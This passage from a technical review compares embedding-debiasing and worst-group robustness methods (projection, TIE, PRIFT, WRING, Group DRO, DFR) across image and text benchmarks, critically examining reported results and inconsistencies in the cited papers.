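| Calibrated projection | 55.0 / 69.2 | 58.6 / 86.3 | 64.8 / 84.5 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| RoboShot | 54.4 / 71.9 | 45.2 / 64.4 | 26.6 / 69.1 | 82.6 / 85.5 |
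| TIE* | 61.2 / 76.9 | 61.6 / 79.0 | 34.1 / 81.2 | 82.0 / 84.3 |
| TIE | 71.4 / 79.8 | 78.8 / 84.1 | 53.0 / 83.6 | 84.6 / 86.2 |
| DAT* | 64.0 / 82.3 | 79.8 / 87.9 | 63.7 / 82.7 | 84.9 / 86.5 |
| DAT | 75.1 / 80.4 | 83.3 / 89.6 | 75.1 / 83.8 | 84.9 / 86.5 |

TIE and DAT have the best results in most columns, but they use the most information. None of the methods that need no labels is best in every column, and on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, averaging prompts outperforms both projections and TIE*. RoboShot's ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because its worst-group accuracies with the two vision transformers match, to the decimal, those published by Adila and colleagues, even though their class prompts were worded differently.

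DAT doesn't lead in every case. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, its worst-group accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 78.9% for the uncorrected model and 82.6% for TIE. On a set of chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, DAT* scored 72.4% and DAT 65.2%, although DAT had more accurate labels. Those percentages correspond to 21 of 29 and 15 of 23 images, so a single X-ray may change the score by about four percentage points.

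Editing text embeddings can also fail badly on medical images. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches are a misleading sign of a harmless lesion, calibrated projection cut worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 21.4%. RoboShot raised it to 53.3%, TIE* to 61.1% and TIE to 65.9%.

*SAGE* independently tests RoboShot and TIE*. The uncorrected model uses class prompts like those of Adila and colleagues. The figures are averages over five models, again with worst-group accuracy first.

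| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 / 84.1 | 75.3 / 81.1 | 75.5 / 96.2 | 23.0 / 76.1 |
| RoboShot | 41.5 / 71.4 | 79.5 / 84.4 | 78.0 / 96.1 | 30.1 / 76.3 |
| TIE* | 38.4 / 84.3 | 69.8 / 76.7 | 77.2 / 95.7 | 31.7 / 80.5 |
| SAGE | 44.9 / 88.9 | 80.6 / 83.4 | 81.9 / 96.6 | 33.8 / 75.8 |

TIE* did much worse here than in its own paper. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 39.1%, compared with the 61.6% that Lu and colleagues report. With AltCLIP on CelebA, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 80.2% to 48.6%. Differences in prompts could explain part of this. The Waterbirds gap of more than 20 points, for the same method, image encoder and dataset, is larger than most of the differences between competing methods.

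## How is projection applied in text classifiers?

The same projection formulas apply to text and image embeddings. The bias is often harder to isolate in text because the misleading cue can be part of the text's meaning.

### Words, styles and topics

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) sorted misleading cues into words, writing styles and topics. They made examples of each correlate with the ratings of online reviews, then fine-tuned BERT to predict the ratings. The last column gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, first on test reviews with the same correlation as in training, then on reviews with the correlation reversed.

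| Cue | Link to the rating in the training data | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "honestly" appears more often in Yelp reviews with higher ratings | 63.4 → 36.4 |
| Style | a language model rewrote Yelp reviews, the better ones more often like Shakespeare and the worse ones more often like Hemingway | 60.4 → 33.3 |
| Topic | reviews of a beer's palate also discuss its aroma (more often if the rating is high) or its appearance (more often if it is low) | 78.8 → 66.4 |

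One can delete a word such as "honestly" from a review before classifying it, but a writing style runs through every sentence, so removing it from the embedding looks more attractive than editing the text.

### Cues that carry part of the meaning

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish irrelevant cues from necessary ones. A cue is irrelevant if changing it would not change the correct label, like the director's name in a film review or the background in Waterbirds. It is necessary if changing it would probably change the label, even though the cue alone doesn't determine the label. For example, "The train leaves at noon" and "The train does not leave at noon" contradict each other only because of the word "not", so even a perfect classifier has to use it.

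Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing each kind of cue with INLP. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on MultiNLI data in which they had made the cue independent of the label. The irrelevant cue was a pair of exclamation marks, and removing it had no significant effect on accuracy. The necessary cue was high word overlap between the two sentences. INLP took around 300 rounds to remove most of it, and accuracy then dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first.

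The training data had no correlation between label and cue, so such a correlation can't explain this damage. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to features that combine the cue with its context. For example, an embedding that has lost "not" can't properly represent "not good".

Film reviews provide a more extreme case. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns that might mislead a classifier. On IMDB reviews, the patterns that best predicted the label were lists of words such as "superb" and "stupid", which are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. Editing these words out of the reviews changed BERT's predicted probabilities by only 0.67 percentage points on average, presumably because the rest of the review conveyed the same opinion. Erasing eight of the patterns from the embeddings with LEACE cut accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2% in a single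 run. The direction that encodes "contains the word *superb*" evidently also encodes much of the favourable opinion.

They also applied LEACE to cues from CivilComments. Most cues were mentions of a religion, an ethnic group or a sexual orientation, but the cue with the largest effect on BERT's predictions was insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. Even so, worst-group accuracy over the 16 overlapping groups rose from 59.0% to 65.4% with BERT and from 55.7% to 64.6% with RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, where the cues were word overlap, negation and sentence length, LEACE lowered BERT's average accuracy by about 15 points.

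Fine-tuning can make even an irrelevant cue hard to separate from relevant ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023), spurious correlations in the training data caused unrelated words to cluster together in embedding space. The name of a director whose films mostly get good reviews could end up near words of praise. Holstege and colleagues suspected a similar overlap when JSE did worse than LEACE on MultiNLI. SPLICE helped on *Bias in Bios* in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, but it can't identify which part of the label's covariance comes from the cue.

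Others try to prevent the mixing during training. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) penalised correlations between the coordinates of BERT's embedding. This raised worst-group accuracy on the Yelp reviews in two styles from 85.0% to 86.6% in a single run. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes a training penalty that suppresses the cue's part of the embedding and strengthens the task's part.

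### PRIFT: moving texts to their group's average

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, avoid fine-tuning the encoder altogether. Their method, PRIFT, uses a frozen encoder called E5 and describes the cue in words, as RoboShot does. Unlike RoboShot, it also trains a classifier. It works as follows:

1. Write a description of each value s of the cue, such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway". Embed it with E5 and scale the result to length 1. Call this vector v_s.
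2. Assign each text to a cue value. By default, choose the description whose embedding has the largest dot product with the text's embedding x.
3. Compute α = v_s·x, the text's component along its own cue's description.
4. Average α over all training texts with that cue value. Call the average ᾱ_s.
5. Replace x with x′ = x − λ(α − ᾱ_s)v_s, where λ sets the strength of the correction.
6. Train a linear classifier on the new embeddings.

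Setting λ = 1 moves the component along v_s exactly to the average, because v_s·x′ = α − (α − ᾱ_s) = ᾱ_s. Gao and colleagues call this step a centred projection.

The classifier predicts each example's group, the combination of its label and cue. Its starting weights for each group are the sum of the embeddings of a label description and a cue description, scaled to length 1. During training, each group's loss L_g is weighted by q_g. The method gives groups with high losses increasing weight by repeatedly multiplying each q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and then rescaling the group weights to sum to 1.

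The table illustrates the projection with three invented reviews. It lists only three coordinates of each embedding, which are the components along the Hemingway and Shakespeare descriptions and the sentiment. The example assumes that the two descriptions are perpendicular, that λ is 1, and that Hemingway texts average 0.7 along their description and Shakespeare texts average 0.6 along theirs.

| Review | Before | Centred projection | Both directions deleted |
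|---|---|---|---|
| "Soup cold. Bread hard. We left." | (0.9, 0.1, −0.5) | (0.7, 0.1, −0.5) | (0, 0, −0.5) |
| "Good fish. Cold beer. We stayed." | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| "O noble pie, thou dost delight me!" | (0.1, 0.8, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

The soup review has α = 0.9, so the method subtracts 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 from its first coordinate. The fish review has α = 0.5, so the method adds 0.2. The pie review moves only along the Shakespeare description, from 0.8 to 0.6.

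The paper is inconsistent about this step. Its general formula corrects every text along all the cue descriptions, but its algorithm uses only the text's own. In the example, the general formula would give all three reviews the same first two coordinates, (0.7, 0.6), hiding the style as effectively as deleting both directions. The algorithm keeps the styles distinguishable. When explaining the method, Gao and colleagues stress that each cue group keeps its own average, which fits the algorithm.

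### Does this remove the shortcut?

Gao and colleagues argue that deleting the whole component along the cue's direction destroys useful meaning. In their view, a group's average carries that meaning, while individual texts' deviations from the average most likely produce the spurious correlation with the label.

The centred projection seems to remove the wrong variation for the Yelp data. It removes variation within each style and keeps the difference between the two styles, but the shortcut depends on that difference, because Shakespearean reviews tend to be positive. How closely a particular review resembles Hemingway has no built-in link to its rating. In the table, both Hemingway reviews now have a first coordinate of exactly 0.7, so the style is no harder to recognise than before.

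The same holds in general. The deviations α − ᾱ_s average zero within each cue group, so the step doesn't change the group's mean embedding (apart from an optional final rescaling to length 1). Any difference between the groups' means therefore stays the same after the projection, but linear guardedness requires those means to be equal.

TIE, the method that shifts image embeddings, does the opposite of PRIFT by subtracting the group's average component and keeping the deviations. Subtracting both the average and the deviations would give x − αv_s, the ordinary projection. PRIFT therefore preserves only one constant more than an ordinary projection does, ᾱ_s, for each cue value. P-ClArC and SPD add back the same constant for every example, regardless of its cue value.

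However, a network can encode a cue that its last layer doesn't misuse. When Joshi and colleagues balanced their training data so that word overlap no longer predicted the label, a linear probe still detected the overlap with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% after ordinary training.

PRIFT's classifier has to predict the cue, so the cue must stay recognisable. This may help, because once the classifier has identified a review as Hemingway's, it only has to choose between "Hemingway, negative" and "Hemingway, positive", and the style can't favour either. In effect, it can use a separate threshold for each style. The projection would then help by removing variation that makes this choice noisier, but it would also remove any sentiment information that lies along v_s.

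The direct test of the centred projection would replace it with an ordinary one and leave the rest of PRIFT unchanged. Gao and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they don't compare PRIFT with INLP or LEACE, the methods they criticise.

### Where the gain comes from

The projection and the group-weighted training were tested separately. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Beer-Concept-Occur contains beer reviews with added comments on aroma or appearance, and the rating scale is reduced to two values.

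| Version | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Yelp styles | Beer-Concept-Occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.4 | 67.9 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| Projection only | 65.8 | 73.8 | 87.8 | 82.1 |
| Group weighting only | 63.4 | 71.4 | 85.6 | 70.0 |
| Both | 74.1 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 93.0 |

On the first three datasets, each part helps alone and the combination helps more. Gao and colleagues write that the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. This is true on CivilComments (16.7 points versus 14.4) and MultiNLI, but not on the Yelp reviews (9.9 points versus 10.9).

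On the beer reviews, projection alone lowered worst-group accuracy by 8 points and group weighting alone lowered it by 20, yet the two together raised it by 3. Average accuracy stayed above 95% throughout. Gao and colleagues don't explain the drops. The smallest group has only 65 training reviews, which may make both the training and the group weights unstable for that group, although averaging over five runs should have smoothed out some of the variation.

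The baseline row is also a poor starting point for measuring the gains. Its figures for CivilComments, MultiNLI and the beer reviews are identical to those Zhou and Zhu list for a fine-tuned BERT, and the first two sets of figures already appear in *Just Train Twice* (2021). PRIFT uses a frozen E5, so the difference between the first two rows probably includes the effect of changing the encoder, and perhaps that of the new type of classifier.

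The groups used for CivilComments may also differ. The 57.4% reported in *Just Train Twice* is the worst result across the 16 overlapping groups, whereas Gao and colleagues list only the four simpler ones.

Comparisons among the other three rows are safer, because those versions presumably share an encoder and a set of groups. Adding the projection to group weighting raised worst-group accuracy by 10.7 points on CivilComments, 8.2 on MultiNLI, 5.6 on the Yelp reviews and 23.0 on the beer reviews. Adding group weighting to the projection raised it by 8.4, 5.9, 3.4 and 10.9 points, in the same order. So the projection seems to contribute to worst-group accuracy, even though it doesn't hide the cue.

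The paper reports conflicting results for the full method on CivilComments: 74.12% in four tables, 78.12% in the text, and 88.12% in another table. The abstract claims an improvement of over 20%, which matches the figure in the text. With the figure in the four tables, the improvement over the baseline is 16.7 points.

Much of PRIFT's accuracy may come from the label descriptions. When Gao and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the positive and negative classes in the starting weights, average accuracy after training on the Yelp reviews fell from 93.2% to 34.3%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.3%. They take this as evidence that the classifier relies on the meaning of the descriptions. But a linear classifier trained for long enough should recover from bad starting weights. This one didn't, which suggests that training changes the weights only a little. With the label descriptions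 alone, and no projection or training, E5 already reached 91.3% average accuracy and 83.3% worst-group accuracy.

### Wording, cue labels and limits

PRIFT has to assign a cue value to every text, including those it classifies after training. Gao and colleagues compared several ways of assigning these values. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Source of the cue value | CivilComments | Yelp styles |
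|---|---|---|
| True cue labels | 78.2 | 92.4 |
| Most similar description | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Probe trained on 10% of the cue labels | 70.4 | 91.0 |
| Probe trained on all cue labels | 77.7 | 92.1 |

Using the descriptions instead of true labels lowers performance by about 4 points on CivilComments but only about 1 on the Yelp reviews. Assigning a text to the wrong group moves it towards that group's average, and identity mentions are probably harder to infer from a general description than Shakespearean style.

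Wording also affects the results. For the style, "A text written in the style of [style]" worked best of four versions. Describing Hemingway's prose as short, direct and concise sentences worked about as well as giving his name alone, so the user can describe a cue without naming it. For the label, a short phrase such as "a [dataset] review expressing [label]" worked better than the bare label or a longer sentence beginning "The following is". Gao and colleagues suspect that the extra words add noise to the embedding.

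In another experiment, language models read the training texts and wrote the cue descriptions. On the Yelp reviews, worst-group accuracy was 91.2% with handwritten descriptions, 90.0% with GPT-4o's, 89.2% with Llama 3's and 88.3% with Flan-T5's. The CivilComments results for this experiment are hard to interpret because they come from the table with the 88.12% figure.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that PRIFT works less well when nobody knows the cue or can describe it in words. It also assumes that the part of the cue a classifier can exploit lies along a straight direction, and it may fail when cue and meaning mix in more complicated ways. They have applied it only to classification, not text generation.

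## Does removing one bias strengthen others?

Most of the experiments described so far measure only the bias that a projection targets. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wring Out the Bias* that projection tends to strengthen other biases. They study CLIP and similar models, which compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings after scaling both to length 1.

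### Why the other similarities grow

Let v be the embedding of a text query, such as "a photo of a loyal dog", and let d₁ and d₂ be embeddings of length 1 for two breeds, labrador and pit bull. Gerych and colleagues define the query's breed bias as

bias(v, d₁, d₂) = cos(v, d₁) − cos(v, d₂)

Suppose the aim is to remove the background. Write b for the component of v in the background subspace, so that projection leaves v − b. The similarity to a breed d becomes (v·d − b·d)/‖v − b‖, and subtracting one breed's similarity from the other's gives

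bias(v − b, d₁, d₂) = (‖v‖/‖v − b‖) · bias(v, d₁, d₂) + b·(d₂ − d₁)/‖v − b‖

The factor ‖v‖/‖v − b‖ is greater than 1 whenever projection removes anything, because v − b is shorter than v. If s is the cosine between v and b, the factor equals 1/√(1 − s²), which is 1.02 for s = 0.2, 1.15 for s = 0.5 and 1.67 for s = 0.8. The second term, which Gerych and colleagues call *bias altering*, is zero if the breed embeddings are perpendicular to the background subspace, but otherwise it can be positive or negative.

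For example, let v = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The first coordinate encodes the background (positive for indoors), the second the breed (positive for labradors), and the third dogs in general. Deleting the first coordinate shortens v from 1 to 0.8, so the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The pit bull embedding is (0, −0.6, 0.8), and the table gives results for three labrador embeddings.

| Labrador embedding | Bias before | Bias × 1.25 | Altering term | Bias after |
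|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6, 0.8), no link to background | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), linked to indoors | 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.36 | 0.58 |
| (−0.48, 0.36, 0.8), linked to outdoors | 0.17 | 0.22 | +0.36 | 0.58 |

If the model associates labradors with indoor scenes, part of the breed bias came from the background, and removing the background direction removes that part. If it associates them with outdoor scenes, the indoor component of the query had been offsetting most of the preference for labradors, so removing it makes the breed bias stronger.

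### Similarities and decisions

A larger similarity does not necessarily change any decision. When a search engine ranks images for one query, rescaling the query multiplies every image's score by the same number, so the order stays the same.

In zero-shot classification, rescaling an image's embedding doesn't change the predicted class, but rescaling the class embeddings can, because a description that contained more of the bias is scaled up more. Rescaling also causes a filter with a fixed cut-off, such as a similarity above 0.3, to accept more images.

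Deleting b reorders the images, although the rescaling afterwards does not. Background no longer affects the ranking, so breed and everything else account for more of it. If image embeddings varied equally in every direction, the correlation between an image's score and its breed coordinate would rise from 0.48 to 0.60 in the example, again a factor of 1.25. The correlation with the third coordinate, which encodes dogs in general, would rise by the same factor, from 0.64 to 0.80. Breed would therefore matter more in absolute terms, but no more than before relative to the content the query is meant to find.

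### Rotating the embedding instead

The alternative that Gerych and colleagues propose, weighted rotational debiasing (WRING), keeps the length of the query. It replaces b with a vector of the same length that favours no value of the bias attribute:

v′ = v − b + ‖b‖w

Here w is a unit vector in the bias subspace with the same cosine similarity to every attribute value. If the columns of a matrix A are the embeddings of the attribute values, each of length 1, then any vector in the subspace has the form Aα, and its dot products with the columns are AᵀAα. These all equal 1 when α = (AᵀA)⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones, so w is A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1** scaled to length 1. Similarities to anything perpendicular to the bias subspace don't change, because v − b and the total length stay the same.

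Suppose the subspace is two-dimensional, with "indoors" at (0.8, 0.6) and "outdoors" at (0.8, −0.6). The first coordinate is what the two have in common, and the second is their difference. The vector w is (1, 0). A query of length 1 has a part b = (0.36, 0.48) inside the subspace, with length 0.6, and a part outside it with length 0.8. The table compares WRING with deleting the whole subspace and with deleting only the difference, each followed by rescaling to length 1.

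| Change to the query | Part in the bias subspace | Similarity to indoors | Similarity to outdoors | Length of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.58 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Delete the subspace | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Delete the difference | (0.41, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| WRING | (0.60, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

All three changes remove the preference for indoors, but only WRING leaves the rest of the query at its original length. Mean projection, which deletes the difference, also avoids part of the amplification. Gerych and colleagues compare WRING with deleting the whole subspace but not with mean projection, so it is unclear how much of WRING's advantage requires a rotation.

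WRING affects other biases whose directions are not perpendicular to the bias subspace. The change is (‖b‖w − b)·(d₁ − d₂)/‖v‖. Gerych and colleagues call the part that contains w a dampening term, but its sign depends on the embeddings, so it can also increase the bias.

Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) had already used rotation on word embeddings in *OSCaR*, because projection also removed legitimate information about gender. In one model, the probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch" fell from 97% to 16% after projection. *OSCaR* rotates two concept directions, such as gender and occupation, until they are perpendicular, and rotates words that lie between them by intermediate amounts. The user has to name both concepts, whereas with WRING the user names only the one to remove.

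### Side effects in image search

Gerych and colleagues tested three CLIP models on image search. They used FairFace and CelebA for faces, with the attributes gender and race, and Spawrious for dogs, with the attributes breed and background. The queries were words such as "attractive", "ambitious" and "exotic" for people, and phrases such as "protecting a child" for dogs. For each query, they measured bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the most similar images and its share of the dataset. They removed one attribute, then measured the bias on both attributes over 100 resampled versions of each dataset.

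They estimated the attribute embeddings in two ways. The text version averages prompts such as "a photo of a man" and subtracts neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person". The image version averages the embeddings of labelled images from a held-out fifth of the data.

In their main figures, any change in the other bias counts as harmful, even a decrease. The signed results in the table are more informative. Each cell gives the remaining bias on the targeted attribute in percentage points, then the change in the other bias in per cent.

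| Method | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 / 0 | 13.5 / 0 | 14.5 / 0 |
| Projection, text | 15.0 / −0.6 | 16.1 / −0.3 | 16.2 / +0.6 |
| WRING, text | 15.2 / −0.8 | 15.8 / +1.0 | 15.3 / +0.3 |
| Projection, images | 4.8 / +26.7 | 4.7 / +20.8 | 4.0 / +5.3 |
| WRING, images | 4.8 / +0.4 | 4.5 / −1.5 | 4.4 / +1.6 |

With text directions, neither method changed the targeted bias much, and both slightly increased it in two models. This probably explains why the other bias hardly changed. With image directions, both methods removed around 70% of the targeted bias, but only projection noticeably increased the other one. Projection's effect also varied a lot, with reported spreads of 16 to 21 points around the averages. SFID, which overwrites individual coordinates, had smaller side effects than projection but removed little of the targeted bias.

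WRING changed the untargeted bias less than projection did in 51 of the 54 combinations of dataset, model, query type and targeted attribute. The largest side effects were on CelebA, where projecting out race changed the gender bias by 1.6 to 21.0 percentage points, compared with at most 2.4 for WRING. Projecting out gender changed the race bias by at most 4.1 points. CelebA has no race labels, so Gerych and colleagues used CLIP to assign them, and CLIP's mistakes may depend on gender.

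These results show that projection can have side effects on decisions. Rescaling can't be the cause, since each ranking uses a single query, so the cause must be what projection deletes. If the image directions are plain averages, as the paper describes them, the averages for men and women both contain whatever the portraits have in common. Deleting the subspace they span also removes this shared content, while WRING restores some of it. The text directions contain less shared content because of the neutral prompts.

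Gerych and colleagues also replaced projection with WRING in BendVLM, which computes separate directions for each query. This again reduced the side effects on FairFace.

On a set of fashion photographs, they removed colour, season or gender and measured how accurately the models retrieved tops and bottoms. WRING mostly maintained accuracy with image directions, but removing colour lowered the LAION-trained model's accuracy on tops from 81.3% to 63.2%. With text directions, removing season lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy on tops from 43.8% to 14.1%. They conclude that WRING consistently maintains accuracy, despite these drops. Projection was also erratic: when it removed gender with image directions, ViT-B/32's accuracy rose from 43.8% to 85.9% on tops and fell from 25.7% to 11.3% on bottoms. The concept directions overlap more in this dataset than in the others, with average cosines of up to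 0.23, compared with less than 0.03.

### Side effects on hair-colour classification

Gerych and colleagues also classified hair colour on CelebA after removing gender, because image search doesn't measure worst-group accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with groups defined by gender or by one of three attributes the methods did not target.

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
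|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| WRING | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 |

*FairerCLIP* (2024) trains kernel functions to debias image and text embeddings together. It helped the worst gender group most but also had the largest losses on the other attributes, up to 4.8 points for age. Gerych and colleagues distinguish it from WRING by its need for labels and training, although according to its project page it can also learn without ground-truth labels.

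WRING's lead over projection is small here, although the two methods differed greatly in image search. CelebA's standard test set contains 180 blond men. If they are the worst group, the first three figures in the gender column correspond to 131, 142 and 145 correct classifications, so WRING got three more photographs right than projection. On the untargeted attributes, projection lost 1.1 to 2.3 points and WRING lost 0.7 to 1.8, though projection did slightly better on skin tone.

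WRING so far works only with CLIP-type models, according to MIT EECS's *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”*. Gerych says generative language models are the next step.

### When one shortcut offsets another

The "Whac-A-Mole" label comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), who tested training methods and data augmentation, not projection. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite images for the task of telling urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The images contain two misleading cues: the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, each cue matches the type of car 95% of the time.

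The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy falls when one or both cues no longer match the car, compared with its accuracy on data with the training correlations. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a training method that gives more weight to groups with high loss.

| Training | Background differs | Object differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
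| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last layer retrained, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With background labels only, group DRO made the model much less sensitive to the background but more than doubled the drop for unusual objects. Retraining only the last layer, which is closer to what projection methods do, increased that drop by just 2.3 points.

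Alavi (2026) explains this pattern with a linear model in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Suppose the car contributes 1 to the score for the correct class, and the background and object each contribute 2 if they match the car and −2 if they don't. An urban car on a city street beside a cow scores 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the model classifies it correctly. Removing the background's contribution lowers the score to 1 − 2 = −1, and the model misclassifies the car because the street no longer offsets the cow. For an urban car on a forest road beside a cow, the same removal raises the score from −3 to −1, but the model still misclassifies it.

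Alavi removes cues by training on edited images, but deleting a cue's exact direction from a frozen linear classifier has the same effect on these scores. Accuracy can then fall for individual groups even though no similarity has been rescaled. Alavi also proves that, in this model, removing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy if the groups include every combination of cues. The UrbanCars results fit this, since the drop when both cues differ became smaller. The proof assumes that the method removes only the cue, so it doesn't cover projections that also delete part of the task signal. The background is the only cue labeled in Waterbirds, so worst-group accuracy there could improve while accuracy fell for birds with some other unusual feature.

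### Side effects in language models

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for similar effects in ten language models. They targeted gender, race, religion or profession with four methods. Two of these were projections, one applied at the second-to-last layer and the other at each of the last five layers. They evaluated the models on StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped continuations of a sentence and whether it prefers sensible continuations to irrelevant ones. The combined score improved significantly for the targeted attribute in 20.6% of cases and got significantly worse for other attributes in 31.5%.

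These percentages also include a prompting method and a method that edits the model's weights, so they don't show how often projection alone causes harm. A lower score can also mean that the model became less coherent, not more biased. The two projection methods often failed even on the biases they targeted, reducing the preference for stereotypes in only 35% and 42.5% of runs. This may be partly because Chand and colleagues estimated the bias direction by applying principal component analysis to paired phrases. In its standard form, that analysis discards the shift that all pairs share.

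Reducing one bias can instead weaken others. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), training a Llama model to avoid gender bias also reduced biases that the training did not cover.

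## How does projection compare with other ways to protect the worst-off group?

Most alternatives to projection leave the bias in the embedding and change how much each training example counts. They differ mainly in how many group labels they need and how much of the network they train.

### Group weights, error weights and balanced data

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, updates its group weights the same way as PRIFT, putting more and more weight on the groups with the highest losses. For example, if the step size is 0.01 and two groups start with equal weights and keep losses of 2.0 and 0.1, the first group's weight is 6.7 times the second's after 100 steps. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example.

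*Just Train Twice* (JTT, 2021) looks for minority examples among a model's mistakes. It trains a first model in the standard way, then trains a second model in which each training example that the first model misclassified counts λ times. Training requires no group labels, but choosing λ usually requires a validation set that has them.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022, is closer to projection because it keeps the trained network and refits only the last layer, using a small set with the same number of examples from each group. Only this set needs group labels, but DFR's accuracy depends heavily on the set's size. *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the largest balanced sets that could be drawn from half the validation data with sets of ten examples per group.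 With the smaller sets, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.8% to 81.8% on Waterbirds and from 87.3% to 72.0% on CelebA.

One can balance the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones, repeating examples from the smaller ones or giving the smaller ones more weight. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), this choice had a large effect on worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but almost none on average accuracy.

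The original papers on Group DRO and DFR reported worst-group accuracies of around 90% on Waterbirds. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) reran both methods on the last layer of a ResNet-50 and got much lower figures. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, published | Waterbirds, rerun | CelebA, published | CelebA, rerun |
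|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 51.0 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 65.4 | 88.9 | 75.7 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 81.2 | 88.3 | 85.1 |

The reruns don't refute the earlier results, because Octadion and colleagues deliberately used a simple training recipe and kept the network's embeddings frozen, whereas the original Group DRO experiments trained the whole network. They also measured accuracy on a different pool of images. Their ranking of the methods is probably more informative than the gaps in accuracy between them. On Waterbirds, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy with all four networks, between 81.2% and 94.9%. On CelebA, DFR was best with the ResNet-50, and Group DRO was best with the other three.

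Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO and DFR with three methods based on explanations of a model's decisions, including the projection method P-ClArC, in settings with scarce data and extremely strong spurious correlations. The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. The most consistent of them was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training data instead of using projection.

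### Why published figures disagree

Reported worst-group accuracy for Group DRO on Waterbirds varies by 26 percentage points. Two papers in the table below also propose methods that combine projection with training: *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) and *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026).

| Where the figure appears | What Group DRO trained | Worst-group accuracy |
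|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | a whole ResNet-50 | 91.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | a classifier on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 | 90.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | not stated (figure from an earlier paper) | 86.5 |
| *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* | a whole ResNet-50 (figure from a 2023 benchmark) | 78.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | a classifier on frozen CLIP ResNet-50 | 75.1 |
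| Octadion and colleagues | the last layer of a ResNet-50 | 65.4 |

Changing only the CLIP image encoder shifted the result by almost 16 points, more than the gains reported for most new methods. Yet researchers often copy results for older methods instead of rerunning them. All the Group DRO figures in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, come from earlier papers.

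Copying results from other papers can also mix networks within one row of a table. Zhao and colleagues test their own method with a ViT-B/16, but for Project-Probe-Aggregate they list Zhu and colleagues' ViT-L/14 result on Waterbirds (87.2%) and ResNet-50 result on CelebA (91.1%). They leave the entry blank for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats tend to be indoors and dogs outdoors. Zhu and colleagues report 90.8% and 94.8% on MetaShift, well above the 82.2% that Zhao and colleagues present as the best result without group labels, though the two papers may have used different versions of the dataset.

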